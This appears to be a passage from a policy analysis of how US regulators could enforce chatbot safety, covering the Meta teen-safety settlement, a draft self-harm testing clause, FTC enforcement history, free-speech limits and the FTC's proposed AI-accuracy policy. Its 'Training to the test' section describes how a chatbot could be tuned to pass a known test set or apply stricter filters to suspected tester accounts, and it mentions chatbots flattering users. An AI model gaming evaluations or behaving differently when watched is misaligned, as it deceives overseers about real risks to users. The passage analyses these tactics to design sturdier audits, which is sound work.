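An investigator could check the time limits with a test account and a clock. The age checks are harder to test, and an accredited outside firm has to test them every year. The error limits for these checks are the closest precedent for a maximum rate of harmful answers, because Meta and the states accepted that the software will sometimes get a child's age wrong and agreed on how often it may do so. If a million 13- to 15-year-olds used the apps, a 3% limit would let Meta treat up to 30,000 of them as adults.

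Small differences in wording also matter. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes a requirement that Meta respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. According to PPC Land, the agreement requires Meta to maintain processes "designed to" reach that figure, so if Meta answered only 80% in time, it might still be able to argue that its process was well designed. The target also doesn't measure whether the answers were right. Even so, a similar deadline would be useful for ChatGPT's alerts to parents.

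The agreement is much looser on what teenagers see, which is the problem that most resembles a chatbot's answers. It mostly commits Meta to keep and improve content policies that the company says it already has. Although the two sides negotiated for more than two years, the agreement seems to set no limit on how much self-harm material may reach teenagers.

The agreement also seems to have no terms on what Meta's own AI chatbots may say. Where it defines which new competitors could affect its terms, it mentions chatbots only to exclude products that are mainly chatbots. The states did not give up their claims from certain other investigations of Meta, which they listed in a separate letter. That letter isn't attached to the agreement, so it isn't clear whether any of those investigations concern chatbots.

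### Auditing and enforcing the Meta judgment

An independent auditor will review whether Meta carries out most of these duties. Press accounts differ on the length of the auditor's term. China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) gives ten years and Fortune (2026) gives five. According to PPC Land, the term begins two months after the agreement took effect and ends 120 days after the fifth yearly report, so it should last between five and six years. The time limits normally last five years, but most of Meta's duties last ten, so the audit will end about four years before many of the duties it covers.

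The auditor can examine Meta's raw data, internal documents and systems, and can talk to its staff, as Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* reports. If the auditor finds a serious gap, Meta has 30 days to write a plan to fix it, which the auditor must approve. The public will see summaries of the findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

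Meta helps choose the auditor, pays for the audit and can comment on draft reports. Companies commonly pay their own auditors, but an auditor who hopes for more work from technology companies may be reluctant to embarrass one. The audit also doesn't cover the ban on misleading statements about teen safety features. To enforce that ban, a state needs majority approval from a committee of six attorneys general's offices and must give Meta 30 days' notice.

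JURIST reports that the courts keep the power to enforce the judgment. Published accounts mention no fixed fine for missing a target, so a state would probably have to ask a judge to hold Meta in contempt. The payments don't appear to depend on how well Meta complies. PPC Land counts at most $17.2 billion in payments over ten years, not the $18 billion Meta announced, and about $5 billion of that depends on whether Meta's rivals accept similar terms.

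In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that the judgment does not address the main cause of the harm, because Meta can keep collecting data on how to hold teenagers' attention and the feed without personalised recommendations is only an option. EPIC welcomes the privacy safeguards in the age checks but says that most of the terms repeat state laws or features Meta already claims to offer. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* reports that the states also gave up their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs for a model that detects users under 13. In earlier cases the FTC might have demanded that a company delete such data.

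Fortune reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers the deal weaker than what his state won separately. New Mexico's court order limits under-18 accounts to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta's limit is lower, at two hours a day, but it doesn't count messaging or videos of at least 22 minutes, so the two limits are only roughly comparable.

The states reply that the judgment creates "real enforceable protections", in the words of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the state attorneys general and Meta told the judge that the relief was substantial and directly addressed the alleged violations. The judge granted the motion the same day. The approval is little evidence of how well the terms will work, because a judge reviewing a settlement mainly considers whether it is fair, reasonable and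 lawful.

EPIC is probably right that the judgment doesn't change how Meta makes its apps hard to stop using. But turning a voluntary feature into a duty has some value, because Meta can't drop its time limits for teenagers as easily as a buyer of Character Technologies could drop that company's voluntary restrictions on minors.

### A draft clause on self-harm

An order on what a chatbot says about self-harm could combine the Meta judgment's numbers with Rite Aid's duty to test before use. The figures below are illustrative, and no agency has proposed this wording.

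1. A harmful response is one in which the chatbot suggests self-harm, presents it as a good or deserved choice, helps the user plan or hide it, or discourages a user at risk from telling another person.
2. An independent tester, whom the attorney general approves and the company pays, keeps a test set of 10,000 conversations about self-harm. At least 2,000 of them run beyond 50 messages, and at least 2,000 use accounts with a history of earlier conversations. Half of all the accounts belong to supposed minors.
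3. An automated grader flags possible harmful responses. Two clinicians then read each flagged conversation in full, and a third decides if they disagree.
4. A version passes if no more than four of the 10,000 conversations contain a harmful response. It must also answer normally in at least 95% of 1,000 harmless conversations about subjects such as grief, crime novels and nursing.
5. The company may not offer a version to more than 0.1% of its US users until the version has passed. Any change to the model, system prompt, filters or memory creates a new version. The company may release an urgent safety fix at once but must have it tested within seven days.
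6. Every three months, the tester draws 20,000 real conversations about self-harm at random, with names removed, and has them graded in the same way. If more than 20 contain a harmful response, the company has seven days to restore a version that passed or withdraw the chatbot from minors.
7. The company reports a failed test to the attorney general within three days, and does the same if it learns that a user died or was seriously hurt after such conversations.

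The clause is meant to keep the rate below one harmful response per 1,000 conversations. A version exactly at that limit would produce ten on average in 10,000 conversations but would sometimes produce fewer by luck, so a version passes only if it produces four or fewer.

| True rate of harmful responses | Average number in 10,000 tests | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3% |
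| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 44% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 95% |

A company would need a version about five times safer than the limit requires to be fairly sure of passing. It would also be tempted to repeat a test it had failed. A version exactly at the limit has a 3% chance of passing a single attempt, but about a 26% chance of passing at least one of ten. So the order should allow a new attempt only after the company has changed something, and should require it to report every attempt.

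A judge could tell whether a company had breached this clause by checking whether the tester's count was above four, without having to decide what a safe chatbot is. The clinicians would often disagree with each other, as the doctors who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI did, and the company could still argue that they had misjudged a conversation, but the order specifies in advance who decides.

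The limit would be hard to defend in public, because ChatGPT's users could still receive about 1,200 harmful responses a week. An attorney general might not want to sign an order that seems to permit them. A limit ten times stricter would be easier to defend, but a test with the same pass mark would need 100,000 conversations. The order could also require the company to investigate every harmful response it learns about, even if it meets the limit.

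Frequent retesting would also be a burden. If the grader flagged 1% of the test conversations, each clinician would have to read about 100 of them. At 20 minutes each, that would take about a week of work. A company that changes its system prompt every few days could not wait that long each time. The two sides would probably agree on a shorter test for minor changes, but they would probably also disagree about which changes were minor.

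A judge might also hesitate to impose a clause this detailed on an unwilling company, because the court in *LabMD* warned against courts running a company's business. An agency is more likely to get such a clause in a settlement.

### Training to the test

Once a company knows which conversations its model will be tested on, it can train the model on them. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful responses in 2% of real conversations about self-harm. Engineers could write a good answer for each of the 10,000 test conversations and fine-tune the model on them. The chatbot might then pass the test easily but still give harmful responses to users who express the same thoughts in other words.

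A company can tune its model to the test without intending to cheat, because engineers naturally fix the failures they can see and managers who have to meet a pass mark will put the test first. Companies can also cheat deliberately, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. A chatbot company could similarly apply a stricter filter to accounts that it thinks belong to testers.

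Hiding the test set makes both kinds of problem less likely, but the test messages pass through the company's servers, so after the first test the company has a copy of all 10,000 conversations unless the order forbids it from keeping or reading them. A test before release is especially easy for the company to spot because almost nobody else is using that version.

The tester can deal with this by regularly replacing part of the set. Suppose a third of the conversations are new each quarter, and the chatbot gives one harmful response in the 6,667 old conversations and 33 in the 3,333 new ones. That would be strong evidence that the company had trained it on the old ones. The company could answer that the new conversations were harder, so the tester should also run both groups on an earlier version of the chatbot that wasn't trained on either. If that version does equally well on both, the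 new conversations probably aren't harder.

The sample of real conversations is the best protection, because the company can't know in advance which conversations the tester will draw. It also covers situations that the test's writers didn't think of. But if the tester relies on the company's filter to find conversations about self-harm, the sample will leave out any that the filter misses. To find those, the tester would need a separate, much broader filter. Real conversations also show a problem only after users have been exposed to it, so they can't replace a test before release.

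A company could also pass by making the chatbot refuse to discuss anything sad. The 1,000 harmless conversations are there to catch this.

### How the FTC policed Facebook and Twitter

The FTC has supervised technology companies under long-term orders, and it was slow to discover serious breaches. Its 2012 order against Facebook (now Meta) barred the company from misleading users about their privacy. Facebook also had to run a privacy program and have an outside assessor review it every two years for 20 years.

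The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, concluded in its report on the two years to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. But Facebook had known since December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after newspapers reported the story in detail.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, to settle allegations by the FTC. It was then the largest privacy penalty ever. The FTC alleged that Facebook had let app developers collect data about users' friends even when those friends had tried to restrict it, and had used phone numbers that people supplied for security to target advertisements. Two of the five commissioners opposed the settlement, partly because they thought it did too little to change how Facebook made money from data.

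Twitter's case was similar. After hackers took over accounts in 2009, a 2011 order required the company to protect users' information, stop misleading them about it and have its security assessed every two years for ten years. From 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked more than 140 million users for phone numbers or email addresses to secure their accounts, then used this information for advertising. Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019 and paid $150 million in 2022, about 3% of its 2021 revenue.

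The assessors looked in the wrong places. They mainly checked whether each company had a suitable program and followed it, and they relied heavily on what managers told them. Twitter's assessments concerned security, but its own advertising business misused the phone numbers. An assessor can confirm that a company encrypts phone numbers and trains its staff without asking which advertisers can use the numbers.

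Someone assessing a chatbot could make the same mistake by confirming that the company has a self-harm protocol and a safety team, without asking the chatbot any questions. The order should therefore require the assessor to test the chatbot and examine real conversations, as the draft clause does.

The FTC improved its terms after 2019. Facebook's new order barred the assessor from relying mainly on management's statements, let the FTC approve or remove the assessor, and required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify compliance personally. This time the assessor did report problems, and in 2023 the FTC cited the gaps it had found when accusing Meta of breaking this order as well. Meta disputed the accusation.

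Even so, Facebook's penalty came about seven years after its first order, and Twitter's came about 11 years after its first order. If an agency takes that long over a chatbot, users will have moved on to other versions by then. The draft clause therefore requires reports within days.

### How to count violations

The size of a penalty depends on the maximum for each violation and on what counts as a violation. The FTC's maximum for breaching an order is apparently still $53,088, compared with $10,000 for breaching Florida's or Texas's consumer statute and $2,500 under California's Unfair Competition Law. New York's Article 47 counts violations by the day. Breaching a court order can carry separate penalties. In California, intentionally breaching an injunction issued under the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate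 violation.

According to Tjoflat, a company that violates an FTC order can owe a penalty for each separate violation or for each day a violation continues. Suppose a company keeps a chatbot online for 30 days after it fails the test. In that time, 100 million Americans use it, and it gives harmful responses to 4,000 of them in 5,000 conversations. Suppose a tenth of these users and conversations are in one state, which allows a penalty of $10,000 per violation.

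| What counts as one violation | Maximum for the FTC | Maximum for the state |
|---|---|---|
| The whole episode | $53,088 | $10,000 |
| Each day | $1.6 million | $300,000 |
| Each user who got a harmful response | $212 million | $4 million |
| Each conversation with a harmful response | $265 million | $5 million |
| Each user of the failed version | $5.3 trillion | $100 billion |

A New Mexico jury has already made a large count of this kind. In March 2026 it found Meta liable for endangering children and misleading users about safety (Leib, 2026, *Meta hit with $375 million verdict in New Mexico child safety case*). PPC Land puts the number of violations at 75,000, so the $375 million verdict works out at $5,000 per violation.

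When there are very many violations, the maximum penalty is a poor guide to the actual one. In the 1970s Reader's Digest broke an FTC order by mailing almost 18 million promotional items that looked like cheques or bonds. A federal appeals court agreed in 1981 that each mailing was a separate violation, which made the maximum many billions of dollars. The actual penalty was $1.75 million, about ten cents per item. Twitter's $150 million penalty came to about a dollar for each affected user. Judges consider factors such as the harm, the company's good faith and its ability to pay.

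Counting violations by the day could instead make the penalty too small to deter a large company. A full year of daily violations would cost about $19 million at the FTC's maximum rate, which a company the size of OpenAI might pay to keep a popular version online.

Counting each harmful response leads to larger penalties, but it also penalizes companies that search more thoroughly for harmful responses. A company that searches a million conversations and reports 500 harmful responses would owe far more than one that searches 10,000 and reports five, even if their chatbots were equally dangerous. An order could avoid this by charging a fixed daily sum, much higher than $53,088, for offering a version that hasn't been tested or has failed its tests, plus a charge for each harmful response the company found but didn't report. The FTC can't raise the legal maximum on its own, so the company would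 have to agree to the higher sum in the settlement.

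## Limits from free speech law and federal policy

Even a precise order can fail if it violates the First Amendment, which stops federal and state governments from restricting speech without a strong justification. A rule that a chatbot must not encourage self-harm restricts what a company's product may tell its users, so the company will probably call it censorship. The Trump administration, which wants a single national policy on AI, also objects to many of the states' rules.

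### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

AI companies can rely on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law that banned selling violent video games to children. It gave games the same protection as books, even though players partly determine what appears on screen. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how social networks remove and rank posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, even if software does the sorting.

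Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), which campaign for free expression online, apply both decisions to chatbots. A developer chooses the training data, the behaviour that training rewards and the system prompt, so in their view a chatbot's answers reflect many human judgements. They add that users have their own right to receive information. They argue that calling a chatbot a product doesn't change this, because books and films are products too.

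Agencies can find support in the same cases. People wrote the game scripts in *Brown* and the content policies that software applied in *Moody*. The *Moody* majority expressly left aside feeds that respond only to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a concurrence whether the answer would change if a company left it to an AI tool to determine which posts were hateful. People choose only some of what a chatbot says. A company that trains its model to refuse questions about suicide methods has made an editorial choice, but nobody at Character Technologies chose the words a character used to ask a 14-year-old to come home to it.

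The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech is the May 2025 order in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies. Judge Anne Conway wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before she could return to the question, and a trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts. Most of the state chatbot statutes take effect in 2027, so judges have had little chance to rule on them.

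A company that convinces a court that its model's answers are its own speech may weaken its defence under Section 230, which covers only information from somebody else. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a mother to sue TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had tried a choking "challenge" that the app recommended to her. The court reasoned that, under *Moody*, the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. OpenAI would have the same difficulty if it argued in one case that ChatGPT's answers were its own speech and in another that they came from third parties.

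### Which rules are most exposed

If a court treats the answers as speech, it will next ask whether the rule depends on what the chatbot says. If it does, the rule usually has to survive strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few rules pass that test, but a rule about other features of the product faces an easier one. The default one-hour limit on children's sessions in Adam's Law applies whatever the child is discussing, so California can defend it as a rule about design. But an investigator would have to read the chatbot's words to enforce the same act's duty to prevent claims of consciousness. Florida describes ChatGPT's use of "I" as a design feature, but an order against first-person language would also control what the chatbot says.

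The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, treats a developer's specification of how its model should behave as protected judgement, but accepts that governments can regulate conduct such as AI-made decisions about jobs or housing. Chatbot conversations are harder to classify under this distinction because the service consists entirely of words.

Outcome rules are the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge. Preventing suicide is clearly a compelling interest, but in *Brown*, California also had a serious interest in protecting children. It lost partly because its studies showed only a correlation between violent games and aggression, while the Court wanted evidence of a direct causal link. The studies that Florida cites against OpenAI have a similar weakness. An agency could therefore prove that a practice was unfair by showing that it was likely to cause injury, but still lose on the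 constitutional question because its evidence of causation was too weak.

Courts have ruled on criminal cases against people who encouraged suicide. William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse, posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide, but it struck down the parts of the law that banned "encouraging" or "advising" one, because they covered too much protected speech. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide.

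Under these rulings, the safest part of the draft clause on self-harm is probably the part that counts a response as harmful if it helps a user plan self-harm. The part about presenting self-harm as a good choice is riskier, since it could cover a philosophical discussion or a scene in a novel. A state could limit that part to conversations in which the user has shown signs of being at risk.

Courts may also strike down a rule that protects only children. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to make pornographic websites check their visitors' ages, but that case concerned sexual material, which states have long had the power to keep from children even when adults may see it. States have no such general power over discussions of suicide or violence. New York may therefore find it easier to defend Article 48's limits on lewd conversation with minors than some of the article's other limits.

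Process rules can face free speech challenges when they make a company evaluate speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess and reduce the risk of exposing children to harmful material, because it made companies judge content on the state's behalf. Companies could cite that ruling to challenge the risk assessments in Adam's Law. A duty to check that parental alerts arrive on time would be easier to defend.

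The Supreme Court gives governments more freedom to require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a product. A notice that the user is talking to an AI fits that description, but a warning that chatbots damage teenagers' mental health might not, because companies dispute it. Rules about what companies claim in their advertising are the safest from First Amendment challenges, since the amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

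### Rytr and the fake reviews

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a feature for writing customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific details with "no relation to the user's input", according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For example, a user who typed only "vacuum cleaner" and "quiet" might get a review about a baby who slept through the cleaning. The FTC also alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

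The agency argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive shoppers. It also argued that offering the feature was itself unfair, because fake reviews would hurt both the people who trusted them and the honest businesses that lost sales.

The commissioners voted three to two to approve the case. Melissa Holyoak objected that the majority had not shown substantial injury and had ignored the tool's benefits, such as helping people draft honest reviews. Andrew Ferguson argued that the FTC should not condemn a tool with lawful uses merely because a customer might use it for fraud. Rytr settled, and the final order, in December 2024, banned it from offering any service that generated reviews or testimonials.

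The Rytr order lasted about a year. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its orders and try to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025 the FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, set the order aside without a request from the company. Skadden counts only one or two other times in two decades when the agency has done this. Quoting Ferguson's dissent, the FTC warned against "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". It concluded that the 2024 complaint had not described a violation of Section 5.

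Ferguson's argument is strong for a general writing assistant, which can write wedding speeches as well as fake reviews. It is weaker for a feature that writes reviews and invents the experiences in them. Even so, a total ban was probably too broad. The FTC could have let honest customers keep a useful tool by requiring Rytr to ask them for the details of their experience and leave out anything they hadn't supplied.

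The Rytr reversal makes the FTC less likely to hold a developer responsible when a user harms someone else with a chatbot's answer. The claims over the Florida State University shooting are partly of this kind. A case about a chatbot that encourages its own user to self-harm is different because the company's product interacts directly with the person who gets hurt. The FTC could bring such a case without contradicting its decision on Rytr.

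The FTC may not want to enforce rules on how AI models behave. Skadden finds no new FTC cases over what AI products can do, as opposed to false claims about them, although it notes the agency's interest in chatbots and children. Commissioners, not a court, made the decision on Rytr, so states are free to try the theory the FTC abandoned, and a later Commission could revive it.

### The proposed policy on accuracy

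The FTC has proposed to examine how developers shape their models' answers. The proposal began with Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order directed the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when states require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) also cites an earlier order, which barred federal agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". The FTC (2026) announced on July 1 that its commissioners had voted 2–0 to ask for public comments.

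The FTC reasons that by marketing AI systems as tools for solving problems, companies imply that the systems are meant to give the best answer the technology allows, and that consumers rely on this promise. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that the agency cites one developer's finding that people accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. The FTC concludes that a company that steers its model toward a goal users neither requested nor expect is likely to mislead them unless it adequately discloses the goal. The agency's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct for "historical injustices".

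According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), it wouldn't matter to the FTC whether a company was motivated by profit, public pressure, employees' politics or compliance with state law. Because the FTC would be alleging deception, it also wouldn't have to weigh the harm against the benefits.

The FTC distinguishes steering from hallucination. If a model invents a court case because of the limits of the technology, the error alone does not violate Section 5. But a company that understated how often this happened could face a case like the one Texas brought against Pieces. Users can also ask for inaccurate output, such as a fictional news report. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC accepts that a chatbot may have to balance accuracy against clarity and brevity.

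The FTC's main target among state laws is Colorado's AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in May 2026. The FTC objects that both versions expose developers to liability for discriminatory outcomes when their customers use AI. Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants, and adjusts it to reduce the gap between men's and women's scores. If the developer hides the adjustment from employers who bought the software expecting the most accurate ranking, the FTC could accuse it of deception, and complying with Colorado's law would be no defence.

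The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to be final. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal with no effective date, and no final version seems to be public.

### Objections to the proposal

Critics argue that no unsteered model exists to serve as a baseline for measuring distortion. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) points out that a model with only its initial training reproduces patterns in text, whether or not they are true, and that developers make it more accurate by steering it. Models also tend to flatter users. A developer that trains its chatbot to disagree with users who are wrong overrides what some of them wanted but makes the answers more accurate.

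Hallucinations can result from design choices too. A developer can train a model to guess more readily or to admit uncertainty more often. If it chooses more guessing because users dislike hearing "I don't know", the model will give more false answers. The FTC's distinction fits a developer who wants false answers, but not one who knowingly accepts more of them to make its product more popular.

ZwillGen also disputes the idea that reducing bias makes a model less accurate. Early facial recognition systems worked well for white men and badly for many other people, and better training data made them more accurate as well as fairer. This is a good answer when the original system makes mistakes about a group, but it doesn't settle cases where a developer adjusts correct predictions to equalise the results, which is closer to what the FTC has in mind.

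The FTC has little evidence of what consumers expect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its co-signatories point out that the agency requires companies to support their claims with evidence, but cites no survey or complaints to support its own. The FTC does quote advertisements, but companies promise different things in them. xAI calls its chatbot Grok "truth-seeking", while Anthropic says it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". A user who chose Claude partly for its safety would have little reason to complain that it sometimes put safety first.

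The groups also argue that the proposal reverses the usual remedy. The FTC normally orders a company to stop making a false claim. Under this proposal, the company would have to redesign the model or display a disclaimer about its own "ideological objectives". The groups compare this to requiring a newspaper that promises the truth to print a warning about its politics. They prefer factual disclosures, such as the sources of the training data or the text of the system prompt.

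Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements and leaving editorial judgement alone. That reply works if a company advertises its chatbot as politically neutral after secretly training it to favour one party. It is much less convincing when the only promise is one the FTC infers from the sale of a useful chatbot, because almost any design choice could break that promise. The agency was more cautious in 2004, when it refused to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced". According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), then-chairman Timothy Muris said the First Amendment left the evaluation of news content to the American people.

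Some of the administration's allies on deregulation also object. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees that conflicting state laws are a problem, since companies generally can't build 50 versions of a chatbot. It counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws, the great majority of them state proposals. But it says the FTC should address only state laws that burden interstate commerce and should avoid "algorithmic speech policing".

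The Cato Institute's *Public Comment re* is friendlier to the FTC's proposal. It argues that guardrails like Colorado's violate developers' free speech rights, and describes OpenAI's decision to make ChatGPT less flattering as a "subjective editorial decision". If a court extended that reasoning to chatbots generally, a state rule against flattery would be as hard to defend as a rule about a chatbot's politics.

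### A self-harm filter under the FTC's theory

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot about methods of suicide. To comply with California's SB 243, the company has installed a filter that blocks the answer and shows a crisis line number instead. On a very literal reading of the proposal, the company has steered the output, because it replaced the answer the user requested to satisfy a state law.

The FTC's exceptions cover only part of this case. Spencer Fane reports that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no concern. ZwillGen says the first exception covers limits on speech that the First Amendment does not protect. That might include limits on instructions that help a particular person die, but it does not include limits on general discussion of suicide and, after the Minnesota ruling, might not include limits on some encouragement of it.

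The filter should still be lawful, because it doesn't mislead anybody. Users know that chatbots refuse some requests, and this user can see that the chatbot has refused. A short notice that the company blocks such answers for safety would remove most of the remaining doubt. The published details of the company's crisis protocol might not be enough on their own, since the FTC wants disclosures that users notice.

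The result could change if the company hid what it was doing. If the filter made the chatbot falsely claim to have no information about suicide, or quietly replaced an accurate answer about a medicine with an inaccurate one, the output would fit the FTC's theory much better. But California doesn't require companies to lie. A company can obey both laws by refusing openly, so SB 243 doesn't create the conflict that the FTC describes.

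A less visible safeguard would be a harder case. A company might fine-tune its model to steer every conversation about death back to the user's wellbeing. A philosophy student looking for arguments for and against assisted dying could then get a one-sided answer without realising why. The company should probably disclose this steering whatever the FTC decides, and could do so in one sentence at the start of the answer.

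### How far federal policy displaces state rules

Federal law can displace state law when Congress says so, when a company can't obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. An executive order directs federal agencies, but neither an executive order nor a policy statement can by itself cancel a state statute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its co-signatories note that a court must interpret Section 5 for itself.

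The FTC argues that a state law conflicts with Section 5 if it requires companies to deceive consumers. That is true, but it doesn't help the FTC much because the agency hasn't identified a state law that requires deception. Steptoe suggests that a company could satisfy both Colorado and the FTC by prominently disclosing that its model puts compliance with state law first. The FTC could still argue that such laws obstruct Section 5 by encouraging hidden changes, but a court might tell the agency to pursue the companies that hide them.

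The December order also pressures states in other ways. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it put some states' broadband funding at risk. It also called for White House advisers to draft a law that would displace state AI rules. The draft was supposed to leave lawful state child safety rules in place, an exception that would cover much of what the chatbot statutes do. That exception applies only to the advisers' recommendation, so it doesn't bind Congress or stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

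Congress has considered several ways to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later attempt by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Its reach would depend heavily on what counts as "development". A state could argue that requiring a crisis protocol regulates a finished service, while a company could reply that it has to retrain the model to comply.

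A Senate draft reported in September would give AI companies a federal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Whether consumers would be better off depends on who would enforce the duty and whether it would cover conversations as well as catastrophic risks. Neither draft appears to have become law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, though a federal standard is possible.

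For now, federal policy has not displaced the state chatbot statutes or the consumer laws behind the suits against OpenAI. A company that ignored these laws because of the executive order would be taking a considerable risk.

### The same words under different leadership

Section 5 has forbidden "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. The FTC banned Rytr's review feature under that wording in 2024, then decided a year later that the wording had never applied to the feature. The reversal came from new leadership, without any new statute, court ruling or evidence about the product.

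A future FTC could just as easily use the accuracy proposal for a different purpose. The current FTC is worried about developers who adjust answers in the name of equity. A later one could say that job applicants reasonably expect software to work equally well for everyone, and accuse a developer of deception for hiding that its software doesn't. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its co-signatories warn that another Commission could use the same authority to regulate what models say about vaccines or climate science.

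The proposal could even help agencies that want to stop chatbots from flattering people. If a company trained its chatbot to agree with users because agreement kept them talking, the company would be pursuing an undisclosed goal at the expense of accuracy. Allan Brooks wanted a true answer when he kept asking ChatGPT about his mathematical discovery. But unless internal documents showed otherwise, OpenAI could say that the flattery was an accidental result of training, like a hallucination.

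State laws with similar wording can also be used for political ends. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from four technology companies after some chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might break the state's consumer protection law. A Democratic attorney general could make nearly the same claim against a chatbot that ranked Trump first.

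Courts can block some investigations that punish speech. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC civil investigative demand to Media Matters, a group that criticises conservative media, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. An AI company could make the same argument if an agency complained about its chatbot's politics and then demanded its records. The argument would be much weaker if the agency wanted the results of tests on how the chatbot responds to users who mention self-harm.

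A specific statute is also harder to reverse through interpretation. A new attorney general could fail to enforce New York's Article 47, but could hardly read it as forbidding a crisis protocol.

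## Staff, money and the number of companies to police

An agency can have a good statute and a sound legal theory but too few people to use them. The FTC has fewer staff than it had two years ago, and state attorneys general divide their staff among many other duties.

### The FTC's budget and staff

Congress gave the FTC $430 million for fiscal year 2023 and $383.6 million for 2026, according to the FTC's funding table. Its staff rose from 1,217 in 2023 to 1,292 in 2024, then fell to 1,225 in 2025. Congress approved only 1,100 for 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*. The FTC had 1,746 staff in 1979.

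The FTC itself asked for the 2026 cut. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* proposed reducing consumer protection staff from 583 to 551 and consumer protection spending from $213.2 million to $194.6 million. Chairman Andrew Ferguson said at the time that the agency was trying to reach a size it could "actually afford", according to PYMNTS.

Ferguson now wants to restore most of the lost funding. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $426.7 million and 1,183 staff, again with 583 in consumer protection. He told MLex (2026) that the agency needed the increase to pay for expensive lawsuits and hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. A House subcommittee chose to keep funding at about $384 million, according to Populist Solutions' *Fund the FTC*, which argues for more funding. The fiscal year began in October 2026, but no final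 figure seems to be public.

Many of the 583 consumer protection staff would never work on a chatbot case. About a quarter provide general support, and others handle consumer complaints or education. Such a case would probably go to the privacy unit, which has 71 people, or the advertising unit, which has 69. In 2023 the agency hoped to expand the privacy unit from 79 to 103, according to CDIA, a trade group for companies that sell consumer data.

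The budget gives no separate number for technologists. It lists 38 people for "litigation technology and analysis", but doesn't show how many of them could test a language model. The FTC created an Office of Technology in 2023, and its first head, Stephanie Nguyen, said the agency needed to "staff up" because it could no longer take each new technology case by case, according to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025) lists only an acting head for the office.

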